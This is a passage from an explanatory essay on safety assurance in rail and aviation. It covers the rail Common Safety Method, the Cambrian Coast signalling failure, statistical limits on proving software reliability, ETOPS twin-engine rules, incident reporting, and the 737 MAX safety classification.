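| Complexity | The software has to handle trains at different speeds |
| Difficulty of monitoring the system and intervening | The controller reports some of its own faults, but not all |
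| Difficulty of going back | The railway could reinstall the relays |
| Other recent changes to the same system | The railway raised the speed limit last year |

The criteria have no thresholds or order of priority, as the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail safety regulator, notes in its guidance. ORR's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2023) gives moving from fixed signals to signalling inside the driver's cab as an example of a significant change. A company may not split a significant change into several small ones to avoid the process.

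The assessment body cannot question the proposer's decision about whether a change is significant. This is a weakness in the method, because a proposer that wrongly calls a change insignificant also avoids the independent check. The proposer must still record its reasons, which ORR may inspect, and general safety law still requires it to assess the risk.

Once the railway decides the change is significant, a team with a wide range of expertise lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard. The team can set aside hazards whose risk is negligible. ORR's examples are a meteorite strike, which is extremely unlikely, and a paper cut, which does almost no harm. The railway then chooses a ground for accepting the risk of each remaining hazard, and the assessment body may not impose a different one.

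### Following a code of practice

A code of practice must meet three conditions:

- the railway industry widely recognises it, or the proposer can justify it to the assessment body;
- it is relevant to controlling the hazard in question;
- assessment bodies can obtain it on request.

If the code meets these conditions and the railway applies it correctly, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. The backing is the industry's recognition of the code and the code's successful use in similar cases, which is enough to show that it is relevant. A company may borrow a code from aviation or shipping, but ORR expects the company to show that the code controls the hazard on a railway.

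A recognised code might require the crossing's lights to start at least 30 seconds before a train arrives. If the fastest trains run at 120 kilometres an hour, or 33.3 metres a second, the sensor that detects them must be at least 1,000 metres from the crossing. A railway that puts it there has nothing more to prove about the length of the warning, because the committee that wrote the code has already decided that 30 seconds is long enough.

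But suppose a bridge prevents the railway from placing the sensor more than 900 metres away, which gives only 27 seconds' warning. The railway could limit trains to 108 kilometres an hour and comply with the code. If it wants to keep the higher speed, it must show that its alternative, such as barriers that close three seconds faster, is at least as safe. To judge whether these barriers make up for the shorter warning, someone has to find out why the committee chose 30 seconds. If the committee was allowing time for a slow tractor to clear the track, faster barriers do not help. A company that departs from a code therefore needs to understand its backing, which a company that complies can ignore.

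### Comparing with a reference system

The second ground is comparison with an existing system. To serve as a reference, that system must satisfy these conditions:

- its use has already proved that its level of safety is acceptable;
- it would still qualify for approval in the country where the change will take place;
- its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system;
- it operates under similar operational and environmental conditions.

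The approval condition stops a company from copying an old design that survives only because nobody has made its owner replace it.

The railway might point to a reference system, such as a crossing on another line where the same controller has worked for ten years. The backing would be that crossing's safety record and the engineering analysis behind its design. The railway can take its safety requirements from either, but ORR thinks a service record alone is unlikely to prove that a high-integrity technical system is safe, because such systems should fail so rarely. ORR expects the new system to meet the same safety requirements as the reference system, including the same backup components and equally careful development. It also wants evidence that someone has counted the reference system's unsafe failures and hours of operation, to check that it fails no more often than its designers predicted.

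If the other crossing has one track and the new one has two, the comparison doesn't cover the risk that the barriers could rise behind one train just as another approaches. The railway can still use the other crossing as a reference for the hazards that both share. For the hazard of a second train, it must show at least the same level of safety using another reference system, a code or an estimate of the risk.

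### Estimating the risk

Where neither a code nor a reference system covers a hazard, the proposer must estimate, in words or numbers, how often it will cause harm and how severe the harm will be. The proposer then compares the estimate with criteria based on EU law or notified national rules, and adds safety measures if the risk is too high. Small changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different safety requirements.

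A 2015 amendment, Regulation 2015/1136, set numerical limits for some technical failures. A failure that could lead directly to a "catastrophic" accident, which typically affects many people and kills several, must happen no more than once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The limit is once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) for a failure that could lead directly to a "critical" accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one. A proposer that shows a failure stays within its limit, and meets the accompanying conditions on development and installation, does not have to reduce the risk further.

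A fault could make the controller miss a train and leave the barriers up. If the most credible result is a collision that kills the driver of a car, the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one such failure in about 1,140 years of continuous operation. If buses use the crossing all day and a collision would probably kill many passengers, the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years. A judgement about who is likely to be on the crossing therefore changes the requirement by a factor of a hundred.

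The targets cover the functions of electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. They do not apply to purely mechanical parts, such as the hinge of a barrier, or to the accident rate of a whole national railway. ORR's *European railway safety legislation* explains that the targets replaced earlier criteria in order to separate the risks of technical systems from operational risks and the overall risk of the railway.

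"Directly" means without any further failure. Suppose a separate signal holds every train until the barriers are down. The controller's failure would then cause a collision only if the signal failed too, and the railway could use a less demanding target if it showed that the combination was just as safe. If the signal fails to stop the train in one such case in a hundred, a controller that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour gives

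10⁻⁵ × 1/100 = 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, so a single fault that both left the barriers up and cleared the signal would invalidate it.

The calculation also leaves out design mistakes, and no formula can predict those in software. The regulation therefore requires the proposer to control them through the development processes that recognised standards prescribe for the relevant target. Even a numerical estimate thus relies partly on a committee's judgement about good practice, so Graydon and Holloway's doubts about software standards apply to it too.

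### The assessment body and recognition abroad

The assessment body may be an outside firm, an individual or a department of the proposer's own company, provided it is independent and competent. National bodies accredit or recognise assessors against an international standard for inspection bodies and extra railway criteria. ORR suggests that an in-house assessor should have different line managers from the project team, take no part in developing the project's safety measures, and be free from commercial pressure.

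The proposer normally appoints the assessor. The assessor writes a report after examining how the company managed safety and quality during the project, whether it applied the three grounds correctly, and whether its evidence supports the result. The proposer can reject parts of the report if it records why. The proposer, not the assessor, declares that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level.

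If the change also needs official authorisation, the national safety authority must accept the declaration. It may demand further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. The authority therefore has to rely much more on the private assessor than the US nuclear regulator does on ASME's committees, since that regulator can refuse a provision merely because ASME has not justified it.

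A manufacturer can also use an assessor's report to avoid repeating the work in another country. Once a company has accepted a system under this process, no other assessor of the same system may call the first assessor's report into question. The new user must show that it will operate the system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions, and that the first assessment used equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. A crossing controller assessed in Spain could then go into use in Portugal without a second examination of the same matters, though the Portuguese railway would still have to show that the controller works safely with its own signals.

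The numerical targets make mutual recognition easier because they are the strictest that anyone can require for it. A country can still set stricter targets through a national rule if it needs them to maintain its existing level of safety. Recognition saves money and time, but a mistake in the first assessment can spread to other railways.

### Later changes and the British version

ERA's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*, the EU rail agency's summary, lists no amendment after the one that added the design targets. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU's legal system at the start of 2021, with changes set out in the UK Government's *The Rail Safety (Amendment etc.) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019).

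British and EU assessors no longer have to recognise each other's reports, though assessors within the UK must still recognise one another's. The original regulation allows a proposer that does not need recognition elsewhere to use an assessor who meets fewer formal criteria. Britain removed that option, along with the clause on stricter national targets. In Britain, a proposer that estimates a risk must reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable", the same duty that applies in other British workplaces.

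RSSB, the rail industry's standards body, plans to review its *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) again in late 2026, after an updated British regulation is released. The schedule comes from an April 2026 note to the guidance.

### The failure on the Cambrian Coast line

The 2017 failure of a signalling system in Wales shows how a comparison with another system can go wrong. The official account is *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). The system entered full service in 2011, before the 2013 regulation. Network Rail, which owns the track, approved the relevant equipment through its own review panel, with advice from an independent assessor.

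The Cambrian lines have no lineside signals. A control computer sends each train permission to move and a maximum speed, which the driver sees on a screen in the cab. In October 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train.

Shortly after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the control computer restarted itself, as it was designed to do when it met a conflict it could not resolve. This happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary restrictions from the computer's memory. A second computer system, called GEST, was supposed to send them again, but this time it did not. The signallers checked their screen, which showed all seven restrictions in place, and allowed trains to run.

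Four trains travelled over the line the next morning without the restrictions. One passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. At that speed, a person would have had three seconds to see the train coming instead of eight. The driver reported the fault, and nobody was hurt.

GEST met only the second of the four safety integrity levels, while the system as a whole needed the highest. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), tried to make up for this by having signallers check the restrictions on the screen after each restart. But the two protections, like the crossing controller and signal that share a fault, were not independent. A single part of the GEST program both sent the restrictions to the control computer and updated the signallers' screen. When that part stopped, the restrictions did not reach the control computer, and the screen kept showing information from before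 the restart.

Alarms monitored the links to the control computer and the screen, but not the part of the program between them. A corrupted database entry probably made that part stop. RAIB could not confirm this, because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while trying to get trains running again.

### What the approval had relied on

Ansaldo had adapted GEST from a Spanish product for use in Wales and on a new high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg. The safety argument for Wales was that the French version met its safety requirements and that the differences between the two versions did not make the Welsh one less safe. Network Rail countersigned the document, which did not mention that the French design was still unfinished.

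The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, had not seen an independent assessment of the French version and raised this as an observation of the most serious kind. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no safety case of its own because the French railway, SNCF, had not asked for one. It sent SNCF's review of a document covering the whole French signalling system. In that review, SNCF had identified five issues with GEST, all since closed. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this and closed its observation.

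Engineers then changed the French system to keep temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart, so that the track maintenance staff, who managed the restrictions on that line, would not have to verify them after each restart. The change also happened to remove the weakness that remained in Wales. Neither Network Rail nor its assessor knew about it. Ansaldo could have made the same change on the Cambrian lines later, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

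The French signalling system could not have served as a reference system under the 2013 regulation. It had not yet entered service when Lloyd's Register Rail closed its observation, so it had no record to prove it was safe. It also differed from the Welsh system in who managed the restrictions, and that difference led to the change in its design.

### What was missing

European rail standards call for a "generic product safety case" for equipment that a supplier may reuse in several systems, but GEST did not have one. RAIB thinks a rigorous one would probably have exposed the flaw, and found that the documents Ansaldo supplied were not an adequate substitute. Hitachi says a product safety case would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercial hardware and software. If so, the approval needed some other argument for trusting GEST, and the comparison with France did not provide one.

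Nobody had written down that the signallers' screen must get its information by a separate path. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements and a team in Spain wrote the program, probably without knowing that safety depended on this separation. The hazard analysis did say that the screen must always agree with the control computer, but the test meant to confirm this contained nothing that would do so. Ansaldo also could not produce any theoretical analysis of what would happen if part of the program stopped.

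As the customer, Network Rail was also supposed to examine the requirements. It had little experience of this kind of signalling, so it had hired specialists and set up review groups, but their instructions did not include critically assessing GEST's detailed requirements.

RAIB made five recommendations:

1. Network Rail should adopt a mandatory procedure for its role as a customer for safety-critical software, including what to do when it relies on a system that someone else has accepted.
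2. Hitachi should review its safety processes so that they identify weaknesses such as the lack of separate data paths.
3. Network Rail should improve how it collects lessons from software failures and shares them between branches of engineering.
4. Network Rail and Hitachi should make sure that staff on the Cambrian lines save the data investigators need after a failure.
5. Hitachi should provide a technical solution that ensures the control computer has the correct restrictions after a restart, at the highest integrity level.

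In the meantime, control centre staff began following each automatic restart with a manual one, then checking the restrictions against a separate data logger, which provided the independent check that the original design lacked. ORR closed the third and fifth recommendations in March 2024, more than six years after the incident (Stewart 2024, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*).

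RAIB also told independent assessors to find out how thorough someone else's review was before accepting its conclusions, and to check that a product's earlier use was comparable to the new one. This advice is hard to reconcile with the EU rule that one assessor may not reopen another's report. The second assessor can follow both only by closely examining the conditions for recognition. On the Cambrian line, it would have helped to ask whether the French system was finished and whether its safety depended on a signaller looking at a screen.

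## How operating experience becomes backing

ORR doubts that a service record alone can prove a high-integrity railway system safe. For example, suppose a level-crossing controller has run for ten years, or 87,600 hours, without a dangerous failure. That is good evidence that it does not fail every month, but weak evidence that it fails less than once in ten million hours, which is the European target where a failure would kill a car driver.

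### What a clean record shows

Assume that failures happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through n hours without one is e^(−λn), which shrinks as λ grows. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, engineers usually ask which rate would have given that record only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the record supports, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate no higher than about 3/n per hour. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures in that time would be less than about 5 percent. A single failure in those hours raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

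For the controller, 3/87,600 is 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 340 times the target. Reaching the target would take 30 million failure-free hours, which is about 3,400 years of operation for one controller or ten years for 342.

The usual target for the most critical systems on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, supporting that target takes three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to accumulate them. Even so, the target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that barely met it would have about a one in ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

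Equipment that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, is easier to test, because engineers can count demands instead of hours. Under British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A laboratory can simulate the 30,000 demands that would support that figure.

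### Why more testing does not close the gap

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion as Littlewood and Strigini in the same year. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculates the average wait to see one failure in a system that just meets a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The wait is over 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

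Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement in a program's reliability as its faults were fixed. In the published data they used, the program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent after one repair to 0.08 percent after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Developers tend to find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

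Testing can be practical for slow systems because a laboratory can skip the idle time between inputs. If a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 1.3 years of testing would be enough for Butler and Finelli's target. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip.

Computers have become much faster since then, so engineers can simulate far more operation. In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that this helps, but warn that the doubt is then about the simulator and whatever decides whether each answer was right. They also deny ever having set the fixed numerical limit on what testing can show that others had often attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

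### What prior evidence adds

Assessors always know something about how a safety system's developers built it, and Bayesian statistics can take account of that knowledge. Before the test, an assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates. These probabilities form a prior, and the assessor revises them as the system accumulates hours without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, when the prior contains no useful knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving t more. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of surviving another million is about one in a thousand. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds on a million needs a prior that already roughly supports those odds.

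A company's past success is weaker evidence than it may seem that its next system will succeed. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of failure, even if it is just like the old ones.

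Later methods require less information from assessors. Few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate, but an engineer may be able to defend a single statement such as "I am 90 percent confident that this program contains no fault that could cause a dangerous failure". Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies to robots, starts from a partial belief like this and makes the most pessimistic assumptions it can about the remaining probabilities.

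The effect can be large. Suppose the program then runs for 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Even on the worst assumption about the remaining 10 percent, the chance that it runs another 1,000 hours without one is about 97 percent, and the chance for another 10,000 hours is about 93 percent. The assessor with no prior knowledge would put these chances at 50 and 9 percent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives such worst-case probabilities for software that runs as a series of separate trials.

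Most of that confidence comes from the 90 percent, however, and someone has to justify that figure. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects the obvious data, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" of a program turns out to be false. When the prior evidence is weak, a longer run of successful tests can even lower an assessor's confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines tests whose results may depend on one another. The most cautious interpretation of a longer run of successes in such tests may be that the system falls just short of its target.

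### From assumptions to requirements

The 3/n rule also assumes that all the hours belong to the same system, that the system will keep working in the same conditions, and that someone noticed and counted every failure. A software update weakens the first assumption, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. On the second, Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of an operating system varies greatly between sites, and that nobody knows how to convert a record from one setting into a prediction for another.

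When failures go unreported, the calculated limit on the failure rate is too low. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 2,000 safety controllers that have each run for five years, 87.6 million hours in all, and has heard of no dangerous failures. The rule gives an upper limit of 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. If customers report only one failure in ten and replace the other failed units without telling the manufacturer, the limit is ten times higher. That moves it from the range for integrity level 3 to the range for level 2 in IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems.

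IEC 61508 turns these assumptions into conditions. Its "proven in use" provisions let a company use a component whose maker did not follow the standard's development process, if the component's operating history is good enough. The component must have a restricted and clearly specified function, and the evidence must concern a specific configuration of it. The company must show that the earlier conditions of use were the same as or close to the new ones, and must analyse and test the effect of any differences. The failure data must come from operation in which users detected and reported failures effectively.

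IEC 61511, the related standard for refineries and chemical works, has a similar provision called "prior use". Here the plant's owner usually makes the judgment. The owner considers the manufacturer's quality and configuration management, identifies the exact device, and documents how well it has performed in a similar operating environment and how much experience there is. An owner can record every failure but may have only fifty valves, far fewer than the thousands of devices a manufacturer has in service. The manufacturer, however, hears about only some of the failures.

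Under either provision, a claim to the top integrity level for a function in continuous use would still need at least 300 million hours without failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at this level, while another part of the standard states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

### The 60-minute rule

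Aviation uses operating experience, without waiting for billions of hours of it, in its rules on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport. US rules have long required these airplanes to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at the speed they can hold on one engine, unless the FAA authorizes more. The danger is that after one engine fails, the other will fail before the airplane can land.

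The restriction suited piston engines. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, a legal history of the rules, reports that in 1952 such an engine failed about once in 4,000 hours. Let r be the failure rate of each engine and d the number of hours to the nearest airport. One engine or the other fails at a rate of 2r, and the survivor then has a chance of about rd of failing during the diversion. If the failures are independent, the airplane loses both engines at a rate of

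2r × rd = 2r²d per hour.

With r = 1/4,000 and d = 1, the rate is one double failure in 8 million hours, the figure DeSantis gives. A fleet of 200 airplanes, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would average one every 16 years.

Jet engines failed much less often than piston engines, and airlines wanted more direct routes. In 1977 the FAA allowed twin-engine airplanes in the Caribbean to fly up to 75 minutes from an airport. On 1 February 1985 a TWA Boeing 767 flew from Boston to Paris under the same limit, with eleven FAA representatives on board watching the engine readings. That June the FAA issued guidance for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in December 1988 it raised the maximum to 180 minutes. The industry calls these flights ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

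### Measuring what fails often enough to measure

The preamble to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency approved particular combinations of airframe and engine. The airplane had to meet design standards for a long diversion, such as three independent electrical generators and a cargo fire-suppression system that would last the full diversion plus 15 minutes. The combination also needed a service record, normally at least 250,000 engine-hours, with few enough in-flight engine shutdowns.

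| Maximum distance from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Calculated loss of both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (piston engines, 1952) | 0.25 (actual) | Once in 8 million hours |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 (limit) | Once in 100 million hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 (limit) | Once in 417 million hours |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 (limit, from 2007) | Once in 909 million hours |

The last column applies the formula to an airplane at its greatest permitted distance. By this measure, a jet at the 180-minute limit is about fifty times less likely to lose both engines than a piston airplane an hour from land.

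No one could confirm a rate of one in 417 million hours by watching for double failures. But an engine that shuts down once in 50,000 hours will do so about five times in 250,000 hours, so its manufacturer can measure the rate. The measurement is rough, because a fleet with five shutdowns could easily have a true rate twice the observed one. It therefore matters that the FAA also examined the cause of each shutdown and required corrections to keep it from happening again.

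Regulators allowed longer routes in steps. An airplane whose engines met only the 0.05 limit could fly 120-minute routes if its manufacturer showed that planned corrections would bring the rate down to 0.02. After a year on those routes, the airplane became eligible for 180-minute routes. Each airline also normally needed a year's experience with the airplane before flying 120-minute routes, and another year at 120 minutes before moving to 180.

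The weak point is the assumption that engines fail independently. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner ran out of fuel because ground staff had loaded too little, and in 2001 another lost its fuel through a leak over the Atlantic. Both landed without power. A measured shutdown rate doesn't account for such events, because a single cause stops both engines. The FAA's rules therefore address shared causes separately. They restrict maintenance on both engines during the same visit, so that a mechanic is less likely to make the same mistake on both, and since 2007 they have required a low-fuel alert on new designs.

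### Counting shutdowns and withdrawing permission

Approval depends on continued performance. The FAA tracks the 12-month rolling average rate for all airplanes of a type worldwide. If the rate rises above the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it and can issue a binding order that requires corrections or withdraws the approval.

The same test is harder to apply to a single airline. Ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year. One shutdown therefore raises the airline's rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, and the rate stays above the strictest limit for twelve months. Airlines feared losing their approval through bad luck, and the FAA promised not to revoke it solely because of a high rate. The airline must still investigate every shutdown. If the FAA finds a common cause or a systemic problem, it may shorten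 the airline's permitted distance or revoke its approval.

The parties also argued about what to count. Under the 2007 definition, briefly cycling an engine's start control in flight counts as a shutdown, even if the engine then runs normally for the rest of the flight. The definition excludes engines that restart automatically and engines that keep turning but do not deliver the thrust the pilot wants. The second exclusion is questionable, because an engine without useful thrust does little to keep an airplane in the air. The FAA wanted to keep counting the way it had since 1985.

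### The Boeing 777 without a service record

Boeing wanted its new 777 to fly 180-minute routes from its first day with an airline. The usual path would have taken years, and the airplane had no record at all. In the FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994), the agency set out five substitutes for experience, none of which it considered sufficient alone:

- Boeing had to design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns, whereas earlier rules had required only that an airplane survive one.
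- It had to review the problems that had caused shutdowns and diversions on its earlier airplanes and show how the new design avoided them.
- One engine of each type had to complete 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and an airplane with each engine type had to fly 1,000 real ones in imitation of airline service. An engine that had already been through thousands of cycles, or flights, had to power part of the flying program.
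- Failures during the tests had to resemble, in kind and frequency, those on airplanes that already had 180-minute approval.
- Boeing had to track and correct every relevant problem, and continue doing so for at least the fleet's first 250,000 engine-hours in service.

This program drew on experience with other airplane types that the FAA had already assessed. On those types, 99 percent of the problems that led to shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 cycles, so a test of that length should reveal nearly all of them. That is a sensible warrant, but the 99 percent figure could be too high if few of those engines had run far beyond 3,000 cycles, because later problems would not have had time to appear.

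Two of the seven commenters on the proposal opposed 180-minute approval before the airplane had flown in service. One suggested starting at 120 minutes and allowing 180 after 20,000 engine-hours if the engine derived from an older one, or 50,000 if its technology was new. Another commenter argued that no completely new combination of airplane and engine had ever been reliable enough from the start, only those closely related to earlier designs. The FAA replied that the industry had never agreed on how to tell a new engine from a derivative, and offered the Airbus A320 as a counterexample. Four months after the A320 entered service, its shutdown rate with one engine type was 0.14 per 1,000 hours, seven times the limit of 0.02, and it took 16 months to fall below that limit. But there had been only two shutdowns in two years, and the early rate was high because the fleet had flown so little.

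The reply is fair to the A320, but it could be made only in hindsight. At four months, nobody could have told a reliable engine that had one unlucky shutdown from an unreliable one.

Critics also objected that no test program could demonstrate such low failure rates statistically. The FAA agreed and left a numerical shutdown rate out of the conditions. Flight International reported that the 777 had flown a little over 3,670 hours by the end of May 1995, or about 7,340 engine-hours. Under the 3/n rule, even a record with no shutdowns would support an upper limit of 0.41 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, twenty times too high. The critics' alternative, 50,000 engine-hours without a shutdown, would support a limit of 0.06, still three times too high. More service would have helped mainly by exposing faults that the tests had missed.

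The FAA's stronger argument was that early shutdowns had mostly come from basic mistakes in design or manufacture, which thorough testing can find, rather than from random failures. The FAA added that airplanes with few problems in certification tests had generally had few in service. Two Boeing managers, Lars Andersen and Chester Ekstrand, defended the program in The Seattle Times' *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (1993), pointing out that the 767 had made more than 312,000 extended flights, with 15 engine shutdowns on the distant part of the route, and that all 15 airplanes had landed safely. This record was encouraging evidence about the 767, but it was not direct evidence about a new airplane with larger engines.

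The FAA granted 180-minute approval on 30 May 1995, a week before United Airlines began passenger service. European authorities were set to allow only 120 minutes, although Andersen and Ekstrand described the American and European requirements as almost identical. The regulators evidently disagreed less about the evidence than about how much operating experience it could replace.

In March 2003 a United 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other to reach Hawaii. By December 2011, when the FAA approved some 777s for 330 minutes, Boeing's twins had made more than 7 million ETOPS flights since 1985 (Boeing 2011). Excluding crashes with other causes, such as pilot error, DeSantis concludes that no ETOPS flight has been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. Applying the 3/n rule to Boeing's 7 million flights gives an upper limit of about one such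 loss in 2.3 million flights. The much lower rates in the table still rest on the assumption that the two engines fail independently.

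## How accidents and incidents change what is accepted

A single accident can show that a rule everyone relied on is wrong, while a long record without failures can only put a limit on how often a system fails. After an accident, someone still has to find out what happened, and someone with authority has to change the rule. In 2022 a seaplane cruising off the coast of Washington State abruptly pitched nose-down and hit the water, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, found that a part controlling the tail had unscrewed in flight, and that mechanics could make critical assembly errors without anyone noticing. It sent recommendations to the FAA, the Canadian regulator and the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* (2026) records that the board closed three of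 them on 15 April 2026, once it was satisfied with what the manufacturer had done.

After an accident, someone reports it, investigators establish the cause and recommend a change, an authority or a company makes the change, and someone checks it before the file is closed. People report their own mistakes more readily when they cannot lose their jobs for doing so. Investigators need recordings and company documents, so the deleted logs on the Cambrian Coast line seriously hampered the investigation there. They must also be independent of the regulator, because its approval of the design may be one of the causes. A recommendation achieves little unless someone is willing to act on it or can be made to.

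### Reports that cannot cost a pilot a license

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

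The FAA started a reporting program in 1975 and soon handed it to NASA. As AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains, the FAA realized that pilots would not trust a program run by the agency that could punish them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and descends a thousand feet too low, which breaks a federal rule. The terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

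- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of aviation law during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she reported the event to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the time when he or she should have noticed it.

The proof of filing is a strip from the report form that carries the pilot's name. NASA stamps the strip, returns it and keeps no copy. It then removes anything in the report that could identify the people involved, except in reports of crimes and accidents, which it passes on with the names attached. The FAA does not ask for the other reports or use them in enforcement. If it learns of the low descent from a radar recording, it can open a case, and the pilot can then show the strip. The FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty,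 so a pilot may be able to use this protection only once in five years.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has collected over 2.3 million in all. In February 2026 it received 8,846, slightly more than half from airline and air-taxi pilots. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and send an alert if they see a hazard that somebody should fix. They sent 36 alerts that February, roughly one for every 250 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area of pavement for a taxiway.

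ASRS cannot order such a change, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the staff do not verify the reports. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from them either, because a rise in their number may only mean that more people are willing to submit reports. The reports are useful mostly for revealing circumstances in which an accepted procedure does not work, and Toulmin would have called these circumstances rebuttals.

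### Recommendations and directives

The NTSB told the Senate in 2019 that it is not a regulator, sets no standards and certifies nobody. It can therefore criticize an FAA approval without judging its own work, but it can only recommend a remedy.

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive ordering their owners to inspect, repair or replace something, or to operate the aircraft differently. Nobody may legally fly an aircraft that does not comply. A list from ARSA (2026), the trade association for aircraft repair stations, includes a directive of 1 July 2026 that gave operators of some Boeing airplanes new instructions for crews to follow if certain circuit breakers trip. It took effect fifteen days later. A proposed directive of the same date would require helicopter owners to inspect couplings for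 cracks and replace them if necessary.

The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive before an accident happens. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) followed Boeing's discovery that a single fault could disable part of the standby power system on two 737 models. In an emergency, the FAA can also skip the public comment period, as it did when it grounded the Boeing 787 over battery fires in 2013.

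A directive corrects a product, but if engineers thought the product was safe because of a general rule, the directive leaves that rule in force, and other manufacturers may be relying on it.

### The four-second pilot

Boeing's 737 MAX met the FAA's requirements, and two of the airplanes crashed within five months of each other. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this by tilting the horizontal tail, which brought the nose down. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would lower the nose of an airplane that was flying normally.

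Boeing had to classify how dangerous that would be, and it chose "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". At that level, the design did not need to use a second sensor. The classification relied on a rule that if a malfunction moves the controls in a way the crew can see or feel, one may assume the crew will recognize the problem and counter it almost at once. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing applied this assumption to the flight controls of all its models, and that the assumption was consistent with FAA guidance.

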